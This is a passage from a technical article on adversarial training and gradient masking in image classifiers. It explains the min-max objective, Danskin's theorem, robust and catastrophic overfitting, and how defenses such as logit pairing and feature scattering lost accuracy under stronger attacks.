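The two-pixel classifier shows how this detects masking. Here the loss is minus the score. With rounding, the gradient at the original image is zero and predicts no change, but the image with pixels 112 and 108 scores 50 points lower, so $\gamma$ is 50. Without rounding, the gradient predicts every change exactly, so $\gamma$ is zero.

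Qin and colleagues measured a $\gamma$ of around 0.1 on CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with four or more PGD steps, and around 10 on those trained with only one or two.

A small $\gamma$ also limits how much damage any attack can do, provided that the loss on the clean image is small. Cross-entropy is never negative, and if a change $\delta$ is within the budget, so is $-\delta$. The loss at $x - \delta$ is at most $\ell(x) - \delta^T\nabla_x\ell(x) + \gamma$. Since this can't be below zero, $\delta^T\nabla_x\ell(x)$ is at most $\ell(x) + \gamma$. It follows that

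$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \delta^T\nabla_x\ell(x) + \gamma \le 2\ell(x) + 2\gamma$$

If a network gives the correct class 90% probability, its loss is 0.105. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the loss can't exceed 0.41 for any perturbation within the budget, so the correct class keeps at least 66% probability. This bound would be a certificate if $\gamma$ were known exactly, but Qin and colleagues estimated it with a 50-step search, which may have missed the true maximum.

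### What happens when researchers train for smoothness directly?

Both groups also trained networks to be smooth instead of training them on adversarial examples. CURE, a method from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalizes the change in the gradient between each image and a nearby point. At a budget of 8/255, it raised a network's accuracy against twenty-step PGD from 0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. On a smaller architecture, CURE reached 36.3% and adversarial training 43.7%.

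The improvement doesn't seem to come from gradient masking. A gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD against the larger CURE network, leaving it with 44.5% accuracy. When Qin and colleagues later tested a published CURE network with stronger attacks, its accuracy fell only from 39.76% to 37.57%.

Qin and colleagues penalized $\gamma$ itself, along with the change in loss that the gradient predicts. This produced the CIFAR-10 network whose reported robust accuracy of 52.81% did not fall under AutoAttack. They also trained a network with the same architecture adversarially, and it kept 49.79%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, their method reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36.

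Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that smoothness is a cause of adversarial training's robustness and not just a side effect. These results support that conclusion, although CURE's shortfall of four to seven points suggests that curvature explains only part of the robustness.

Qin and colleagues also suggest that ordinary adversarial training may mask gradients to some extent. When they strengthened their attack on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network lost 5.64 points of accuracy, while a network trained for smoothness lost 2.18. But the stronger attack also follows gradients, aiming at each wrong class in turn. Any masking can't have been severe, because the gradients led to the extra errors once the attack had the right target.

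### Some defenses fell with usable gradients

Several of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 hid gradients, and one of them, k-winners-take-all, did so on purpose. For others, the original tests failed to expose the weakness because the attack optimized the wrong objective or stopped too early.

Roth and colleagues (2019) built a detector that adds random noise to an input and checks how much the network's class scores shift. They reported catching 71.4% of adversarial examples at a budget of 8/255. The detector catches two kinds of abnormality. PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong answer, while attacks that minimize the change stop so close to the boundary that a little noise flips the answer back. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a normal image from another class and used PGD to imitate its scores. The detector caught at most 17% of these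 adversarial examples, and none after the attackers also averaged over the noise.

The original attacks would still have failed with better gradients. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. When the loss is inconsistent, an attack can fail even if it maximizes the loss.

A defense by Pang and colleagues (2020) falls between the two explanations. They trained a network to map images close to a fixed point for their class, and classified new images by the nearest point. The best class typically scored near 0 and the others near −200, which makes cross-entropy hard to optimize. Shrinking the scores lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. But when Tramèr and colleagues altered images to move them straight toward the fixed points of other classes, accuracy fell below 0.5%. The distances that the network used to classify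 images had a good gradient, even though the standard loss had a poor one.

Another defense had been tested with too weak an attack. Pang and colleagues (2019) trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes and reported 48.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the design that would hide gradients. The original test had used ten steps, each a tenth of ε. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated runs and a second type of attack reduced it to zero.

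All these defenses made a particular attack fail, and their designers mistook that for robustness. Adversarial training is less exposed to this mistake because it adds no component to the network and leaves the usual scores in place, so standard attacks are still suitable for testing it. Cross-entropy is an imperfect loss for these attacks, though. It is higher when the network puts 35% on the correct class and spreads the rest thinly than when it puts 40% on the correct class and 60% on a single wrong class, although the network is wrong only in the second case. The DLR loss avoids this flaw because it is positive only when the network is wrong, but switching to it made almost no difference on the seven CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's audit.

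### Adversarial training hides gradients on MNIST

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found a clear case of masking caused by PGD adversarial training. They trained a network on MNIST against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, then attacked it under the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The table gives its accuracy on 1,000 digits.

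| Network and attack | ℓ2, budget 2 | ℓ1, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-trained, PGD or its ℓ1 variant | 78.1% | 66.9% |
| ℓ∞-trained, gradient-free attack | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| ℓ∞-trained, all attacks combined | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary network, all attacks combined | 8.5% | 12.4% |

The network is barely more robust than an ordinary network to changes it never trained on, although gradient attacks alone make it seem much more robust. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had already reported in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model was highly vulnerable to ℓ2 changes.

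Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore small pixel values. One filter in Mądry and colleagues' own network computes roughly

$$\max(0,\ 0.6 \times (x - 0.3))$$

for a pixel of value $x$. Most MNIST pixels are 0, the black background. An ℓ∞ attack can raise them only to 0.3, where the filter still outputs zero. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, and the filter's output for each jumps to 0.42. But the filter is flat between 0 and 0.3, so its gradient gives no hint of which pixels to change. A gradient-free attack can find them by trial and error.

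This works because MNIST digits are almost purely black and white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) got similar ℓ∞ robustness from an ordinary network by rounding every pixel to black or white. That shortcut isn't available for CIFAR-10 pictures. When Tramèr and Boneh attacked an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network under ℓ1, the gradient attack left it with 19.4% accuracy and the gradient-free attack left it with 52.7%, so following the gradients worked better on that network.

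Mądry and colleagues claimed only ℓ∞ robustness for their MNIST network, and that claim has held up. The gradient masking matters more when someone trains a network against several norms at once. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on whichever of the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks was strongest for each digit. Its accuracy was 70% or more against each gradient attack separately, but only 52.4% when a digit counted as an error if any attack succeeded, including the gradient-free ones. The network had learned the same threshold filters. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also reports masked gradients in MNIST networks trained against several norms, and links them to these filters.

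Training on PGD examples doesn't guarantee usable gradients, because a network can lower its training loss by making PGD miss its errors instead of removing them. A network that Tramèr and Boneh trained only against ℓ2 changes had real ℓ2 robustness, with 71.8% accuracy under all attacks. Its accuracy against ℓ2 PGD alone was 74.7%, lower than the ℓ∞-trained network's misleading 78.1%. Learning the threshold filters would therefore have given it a lower training loss, but training happened to reach a different solution that didn't mask gradients.

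### Usable gradients don't make a network robust

Usable gradients give an attack a fair chance of finding a network's errors, so the reported accuracy under attack is more believable, but it may still be low. A network that gives the same answer for every picture has a perfectly flat loss but only 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Cascade adversarial training, the other defense that held up in the 2018 study, had a reported accuracy of only about 16%.

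Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, compared two adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. During attacks at ε = 0.1, their average losses rose along similar paths, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the accuracies were also close at ε = 0.1, where Durgule recorded the losses, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The gradient directions are better evidence because, at the start of the attack, they were much steadier from step to step in the network that scored 8.35% at ε = 0.2.

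Ordinary networks are a simpler example of the same point. The network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with had gradients good enough for twenty steps of PGD to cut its accuracy to 0.2%. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under that attack to 56.9%.

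## What does training against the worst case achieve?

Adversarial training removes errors because it minimizes the highest loss an attacker can cause within the perturbation budget. For a linear classifier, a short calculation shows how this changes which features the classifier relies on. No such calculation exists for deep networks, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

### The min-max objective

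Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that any allowed change could cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images $x$ with labels $y$. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

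If the inner maximum, the highest loss within the budget, is low enough for an image, every attack within the budget fails on it, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. With cross-entropy, a loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that the correct class has more than half the probability. So if the inner maximum is below 0.69, the network classifies every allowed version of the image correctly.

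For CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and hold the weights fixed.
2. Start each image at a random point within the budget of 8/255 and run seven PGD steps of size 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using their correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little in the opposite direction.
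5. Discard the perturbed images.

Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running PGD several times per batch, because by the time training returns to the same image, the weights have changed and PGD starts from a new random point. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, so adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation per batch as ordinary training.

### Is the training step a step in the right direction?

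Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, but changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Lowering the loss on the current adversarial example might therefore raise the loss on another perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result about the slope of a function defined as a maximum.

Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss on one image and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta,\delta)$ for its worst case. The theorem has three conditions. The set $S$ must be closed and bounded, $g$ must be differentiable in the weights for every $\delta$, and that derivative must vary continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. The slope of the worst-case loss in any direction $h$ is then

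$$\phi'(\theta, h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h^{T}\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every perturbation that reaches the maximum. If only one perturbation $\delta^*$ does, the formula simplifies to $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$. The gradient at the adversarial example is then exactly the gradient of the worst-case loss, and a small enough step against it makes the worst case better. The worst perturbation still shifts a little as the weights move, but for a small step this shift has a negligible effect on the loss.

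Mądry and colleagues also stated that stepping against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss, even when several maximizers tie. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. Cevher, a coauthor, gives a very short version in lecture slides titled *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be $x\delta$, where $x$ is the only weight and $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is $|x|$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. Every $\delta$ ties there, and the gradient for $\delta = 1$ is 1, so training on that $\delta$ would move $x$ away from 0. Mądry and colleagues had shown that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and inferred that moving the other way lowers it, but at the kink in $|x|$ both directions raise it.

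Ties can also cause trouble when the worst-case loss can still be lowered. Suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, both currently zero, and two perturbations tie with losses of $3u + v$ and $-3u + v$. The gradient for the first perturbation is (3, 1). A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $u$ to −0.3 and $v$ to −0.1, which lowers the first loss by 1.0 but raises the second by 0.8. Lowering $v$ alone would have reduced both losses.

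Such ties or near-ties seem to be common. When Cevher compared perturbations optimized from different starting points, the perturbations stayed well apart but had similar losses. Latorre and colleagues designed a training method that computes a better direction, and on CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, which are standard components, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why.

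Real networks break the theorem's conditions in other ways too. ReLU units put kinks in the loss, although Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands on one. The larger problem is that PGD may stop at a local peak. They reply that the theorem still applies to a smaller region around that peak, within which it is the maximum. The training step then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but may not lower a higher peak elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if PGD stops far below the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but observes that training works well in practice.

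### A linear classifier, worked exactly

Ties do less harm when the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for a linear classifier with a standard loss. In that case, by the version of the theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the gradient at any maximizer is a valid subgradient. A small step against a subgradient may temporarily raise the loss, but it brings the weights closer to their optimal values.

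A linear classifier also has a formula for its worst case. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The margin, $y(w \cdot x + b)$, is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget does the most damage by moving every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The worst-case margin is

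$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\left(w \cdot (x+\delta) + b\right) = y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For the two-pixel classifier with a budget of 8, the subtracted term is the 40 points found earlier.

Now take an input with 101 features and a budget of 0.1. One strong feature has a value of 1 and a weight of 1. The other hundred are weak, each with a value of 0.05 and a weight of 0.2. Together the weak features contribute 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, as much as the strong one.

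| Features in use | Margin | Sum of absolute weights | Lost to the attack | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 2 | 21 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Strong feature only | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training keeps the weak features because they double the margin. But each unit of weight on a weak feature adds only 0.05 to the margin and lets the attacker subtract 0.1, so training against the worst case removes these features. The resulting classifier has nothing for an attacker to bypass, and it doesn't hide its gradient. Its margin is still 0.9 after the best possible attack, which an attacker can compute in one step.

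Random noise would not have exposed the problem. If every feature moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the margin of the 101-feature classifier typically changes by about 0.22, a tenth of the change the attacker achieves, because most of the changes cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with two kinds of random noise. Networks trained on the noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM adversarial examples, about the same as an undefended network (89.4%). Training on FGSM examples lowered the error to 17.9%, although FGSM is a single-step attack and therefore a weak test.

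Adversarial training subtracts the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin inside the loss, so the term stops mattering once the margin is large enough. Weight decay looks similar, but it adds a penalty on large weights to the loss itself, so it penalizes them however large the margin is. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training on MNIST with ε = 0.25, whereas weight decay with a coefficient a hundred times smaller was too strong for the network to fit its training data.

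Trained classifiers show the same shift. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that ordinary training put weight even on pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put weight on only a few strongly correlated ones. Adding weakly correlated pixels to an ordinary classifier eventually raised its clean accuracy while lowering its robustness.

### Why the adversarial examples must be new

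The linear case also shows how adversarial training can fail. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which the attacker perturbs all the data, the trainer fits the model fully to the perturbed data, and the two keep alternating.

In the 101-feature example, the attack moves each weak feature from 0.05 to −0.05. Negative values now indicate this class, so a model fitted to those inputs gives the weak features negative weights. The next attack pushes the features the other way, to 0.15, and the weights turn positive again, so the model never stops using the weak features. Balcan and colleagues proved that this procedure may never converge when there are many weak features.

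They also ran it on artificial data with one strong feature that was right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones. Taking turns gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. When they instead put the formula for the worst case directly into the loss, the model learned to rely mostly on the strong feature, and its clean and robust accuracy were both 70%. Clean accuracy was 30 points lower because the weak features were informative too.

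PGD adversarial training avoids most of this problem by changing the weights only slightly before it computes new adversarial examples. Balcan and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps between attacks while training a model to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With one step, alternating between attacks and training was about as robust as training on the exact formula for the worst-case loss. Taking two steps lowered robust accuracy by about ten points, and taking three lowered it by almost twenty. They found the one-step result surprising, but Danskin's theorem explains it. For a linear model, the gradient at the current worst-case example is the gradient of the exact worst-case loss, so both methods take the same first step. They differ only when the trainer reuses old adversarial examples.

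### How well does PGD solve the inner problem?

No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, and the loss can have many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues explored these peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, continuing each run until the loss levelled off.

The runs ended at different peaks, which were about as far apart as random points in the budget and lay in nearly perpendicular directions. But for any one image, the final losses were almost the same, with no outliers. Halfway between two peaks, the loss was lower but still well above its value at a random point.

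Mądry and colleagues conjecture from these results that other attacks using only gradients would gain little over PGD. If 100,000 PGD runs all reach about the same loss, another gradient method will probably reach it too. They compare this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with realistic computing power. They treat gradient methods as the realistic limit because almost all optimization in machine learning uses them.

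The losses also clustered on ordinary networks, but at a much higher level. The clustering is evidence that PGD measures the worst case fairly well, and the low level on adversarially trained networks is evidence that their worst case really is better. Neither finding rules out a narrow, higher peak that random starts almost never reach. All the runs also maximized the same cross-entropy loss, so they couldn't show what an attacker might gain by targeting a particular wrong class. In Croce and Hein's audit, targeting lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 networks by about two more points.

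Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured how close PGD gets to a peak during training. For an original image $x^0$ and a perturbed image $x$, their measure is

$$c(x) = \varepsilon\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 - (x - x^0)^{T}\nabla_x L(x)$$

This quantity is the largest further increase in loss that the gradient at $x$ predicts for any move within the attacker's budget. In the two-pixel example, where the loss is the negative of the score, it starts at 40, falls to 15 after one PGD step and reaches zero after two. At zero, the gradient predicts no further increase, although the loss may be higher elsewhere in the budget.

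On a CIFAR-10 network, adversarial examples with lower values of $c$ also caused more errors. The best training runs produced values of $c$ closer to zero, even though the average loss was almost the same in all runs. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 40, at a step size of ε/6, made little difference to the final robustness. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the budget from one side to the other, and the extra precision from further steps was mostly unnecessary.

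A rough solution to the inner problem can be good enough, at least early in training, when precision matters least. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data, and the final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. Using a single large step throughout training is riskier because it can leave a network with no robustness to PGD.

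### Robustness needs a larger network

Solving the min-max problem well doesn't help if even the best solution has a high loss. The lowest achievable loss depends on the network's capacity, roughly its size. A fairly simple boundary can separate the original images, but a robust classifier has to keep the whole box of allowed changes around each image on the correct side, which may require a much more complicated boundary.

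Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD, they gave the same answer for every image. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a standard residual network on CIFAR-10 with one whose layers were ten times wider. The table gives accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255.

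| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Standard | PGD adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Widening the network without adversarial training barely improved robustness. With adversarial training, the wider network gained two points of robust accuracy and eight points of clean accuracy, so the extra capacity mainly reduced the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes.

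### What if the attack maximizes the wrong thing?

The inner problem is not concave, so PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case. Such guarantees exist only for much simpler settings. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, by Mianjy and Arora, proves that the inner attack converges for two-layer networks using a modified loss, but its result for full training assumes that the classes are linearly separable.

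PGD maximizes cross-entropy, not the number of errors, so even a perfect solution to that maximization might not be an adversarial example. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, regard this as a basic flaw in the method. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error. Training lowers that bound, which forces the error down, but an attack that raises the bound need not raise the error.

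One proposal is to give the trainer and the attacker different objectives. The trainer still minimizes cross-entropy. The attacker runs a separate attack for each wrong class $j$, maximizing the difference $z_j - z_y$ between that class's score and the correct one, and keeps the most successful result. If the true maximum of this difference is below zero for every wrong class, the image has no adversarial example. Finding that maximum in a deep network is still a non-concave problem, so the attack is not guaranteed to find it.

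The flaw seems to matter little in practice. Robey and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with the usual method and with their own, and saved each network at its most robust point. Under 40 steps of PGD, accuracy was 45.9% with the usual method and 45.2% with theirs. They also tested their attack on nine of the most robust networks on RobustBench, and with 30 steps per wrong class it came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack on every one. The clearest benefit of their method appeared later in training, when networks trained the usual way began to lose robustness.

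### Robustness partly fades on new images

The min-max objective applies to the training images, but users care about new ones. With ordinary training, networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least don't get worse, however long training continues. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that prolonged adversarial training can make networks less robust on new images, which it calls robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after a scheduled cut in the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on adversarial versions of the training images continued to drop.

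It also occurred on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. These are the results for ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy for overfitting in adversarial training is to stop early. Rice and colleagues showed that ordinary PGD adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, matched TRADES, which had seemed substantially better. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its accuracy under attack fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when they let training run to the end. They chose the stopping points using test accuracy, which slightly inflates the best figures. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on the weights or altered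 copies of the training images, did no better than stopping early. Only additional unlabeled images sometimes helped further.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Robey and colleagues blame the attacker's objective, because their method lost only 0.2 points between its best point in training and the end, compared with 6.5 for the usual method. But they tested this on one small architecture and one dataset. Others blame a shortage of data. Even simple models can need far more labeled examples to become robust than to become accurate, according to the survey of earlier work in *Does Order Matter* (2026).

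*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images on which a network loses its robustness late in training. The network still classifies the unmodified images correctly, but they have moved closer to the decision boundary, probably because the network has memorized noise in its training images. The linear example suggests why memorizing noise would hurt robustness more than clean accuracy. A weight on a feature that matched the training labels only by chance adds nothing to the average margin on new images, but it still lets an attacker reduce the margin by ε per unit of weight.

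Robust overfitting makes a network less robust but doesn't inflate its measured robustness. Researchers measure accuracy on images the network never trained on, so one trained for too long gets a lower score.

### Real robustness can still come with an inflated number

The min-max objective explains why adversarially trained networks are robust, but whether their reported accuracy held up under later attacks depended on how thoroughly researchers had tested them. Rice and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 network against PGD and stopped training when it performed best, but AutoAttack still cut its reported robust accuracy by about a third. An ordinary network would have scored close to zero, so much of the reported robustness was real.

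## What happens when the attack used in training is weak?

A network trained on weak adversarial examples can reach a low training loss without becoming robust. It usually ends up less robust than a network trained with PGD, and if its designers also tested it with a weak attack, its reported accuracy later falls sharply under stronger attacks. Several methods that kept the min-max form of adversarial training but changed the attack inside it had this problem. They come close to a controlled test of why PGD adversarial training held up, although most changed other things too.

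### How a network learns to spoil a one-step attack

Training with multi-step attacks took too much compute on ImageNet, so Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017) used a single gradient step toward the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The trained network, a version of the standard Inception v3 architecture, resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains why training on one-step examples can fail. The model can reach a low loss on these examples because no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss. But it can also reach a low loss when such perturbations exist, if the gradient at the original image points away from them and the one-step attack misses them.

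Suppose an attack can change one pixel's value by up to 8, and the loss is 0.1 if the value falls by 8 and 3 if it rises by 8. A good attack would raise it. But if the loss curve has a small kink, so that the loss falls as the value rises within one unit of the original, the gradient there points toward lowering the value. A single-step attack then lowers it by 8 and reaches a loss of only 0.1. Training on that example corrects almost nothing, although raising the value by 8 would still give a loss of 3.

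Measurements on the Inception network are consistent with this. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The similarity between the directions of the two attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means identical directions. The average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply gone flat.

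One-step examples computed on the adversarially trained network made it misclassify 26.6% of test images. Examples computed the same way on a different, undefended network raised its error rate to 36.3%, so attackers did better without the trained network's own gradient. The examples computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks, causing 31.1% errors on an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, rather than only making the network more resistant to it.

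Taking a small random step before computing the gradient restores much of the attack's strength. In the one-pixel example, seven out of eight random starting points lie outside the kink, so the gradient there points the right way.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* also proposed a repair: adding adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks, which the network in training can't weaken by changing its own weights. The method won the first round of a 2017 defense competition in which attackers had no access to the weights. Athalye and colleagues left it out of their 2018 study because the paper claimed robustness only in that setting.

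### Catastrophic overfitting and its repairs

One-step training can go well for many passes through the data and then collapse. Accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero, often within a single pass, while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or rises. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) called this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, which is slower and leaves most of the robustness in place.

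Wong and colleagues found that one-step training could work on CIFAR-10 if each attack started at a random point and took a step slightly larger than the budget. Small changes to the attack made a large difference. The average pixel changes in this table are calculated from the starting point and step size, with a budget of 8/255.

| Starting point | Step size | Average change to each pixel value | Accuracy under PGD |
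|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 6.9/255 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8/255 | 0% |

A step of 16 is as long as the whole allowed range, so every pixel value ends at the edge of the budget wherever it started. With a step of 10, some values stop short of the edge.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, concluded that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller, because a linear prediction of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. At larger perturbation budgets, one-step training collapses even with a random start. They also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer, so the collapse doesn't require a deep network.

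Their repair, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradient changes direction within the budget:

$$\Omega(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\right)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty is 0 if the gradients at the two points have the same direction and 2 if they have opposite directions. In the one-pixel example, seven of eight random points would give a penalty of 2, which would push training to remove the kink. The penalty is closely related to the smoothness penalties that can partly replace adversarial training.

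Wong and colleagues used a simpler safeguard that detects the collapse but doesn't prevent it. They periodically ran PGD on a small batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped.

A network trained with the working version of the one-step method held up against AutoAttack. Croce and Hein lowered its accuracy from 46.06% to 43.21%, a loss of 2.85 points, about the same as for Mądry and colleagues' contest network. So a one-step attack can be strong enough for training if it keeps finding high-loss perturbations as the network changes.

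### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which penalizes a network for giving different scores to a clean image and its adversarial version. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, against attacks aimed at a particular wrong label.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced the accuracy of adversarial logit pairing under attack to 0.6% in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They used ordinary PGD within the same threat model, but ran it for many more steps.

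The training attack took several steps, so it didn't have FGSM's weakness, but it aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, and the worst perturbation for an image usually leads to some other class. The pairing penalty makes this more serious because the penalty is small whenever the training example barely changes the scores, even if a worse example exists nearby. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the loss around each image was bumpier than it is for an ordinary network, which explains why short attacks got stuck.

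Logit pairing added the penalty, aimed the attack at a random class, and mixed clean images into training. Because it made these changes all at once, the break shows that the combination failed, but not how much of the failure came from the targeting.

### Four methods that lost more than 20 points

The AutoAttack audit included four CIFAR-10 methods whose designers had replaced the usual inner maximization:

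- **Feature scattering.** Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, perturbed a whole batch of images together. One gradient step pushed the batch's internal features as far as possible from those of the clean images, without using the labels.
- **Bilateral training.** The same two researchers designed this method (2019) around a one-step attack toward the wrong class that the network found most confusing. It changes the training label as well as the image.
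- **Adversarial interpolation.** Zhang and Xu (2020) moved each image toward another image in the network's feature space, and adjusted the label too.
- **Sensible adversarial learning.** Kim and Wang (2020) used an iterative attack but stopped it once the loss passed a threshold, for example when the correct class fell to 70% probability.

Zhang and Wang left out the labels because of a problem called label leaking. A one-step perturbation can depend so closely on the correct label that the network classifies the image from the perturbation instead of the picture itself. Such a network can be more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones. Removing the labels avoids this, but the attack is no longer designed to cause a classification error.

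All four methods had higher clean accuracy and much higher reported robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' contest network. The table gives Croce and Hein's results, with two columns for individual components of AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean | Reported | Cross-entropy attack | Targeted DLR attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
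| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Sensible learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| PGD training (contest network) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

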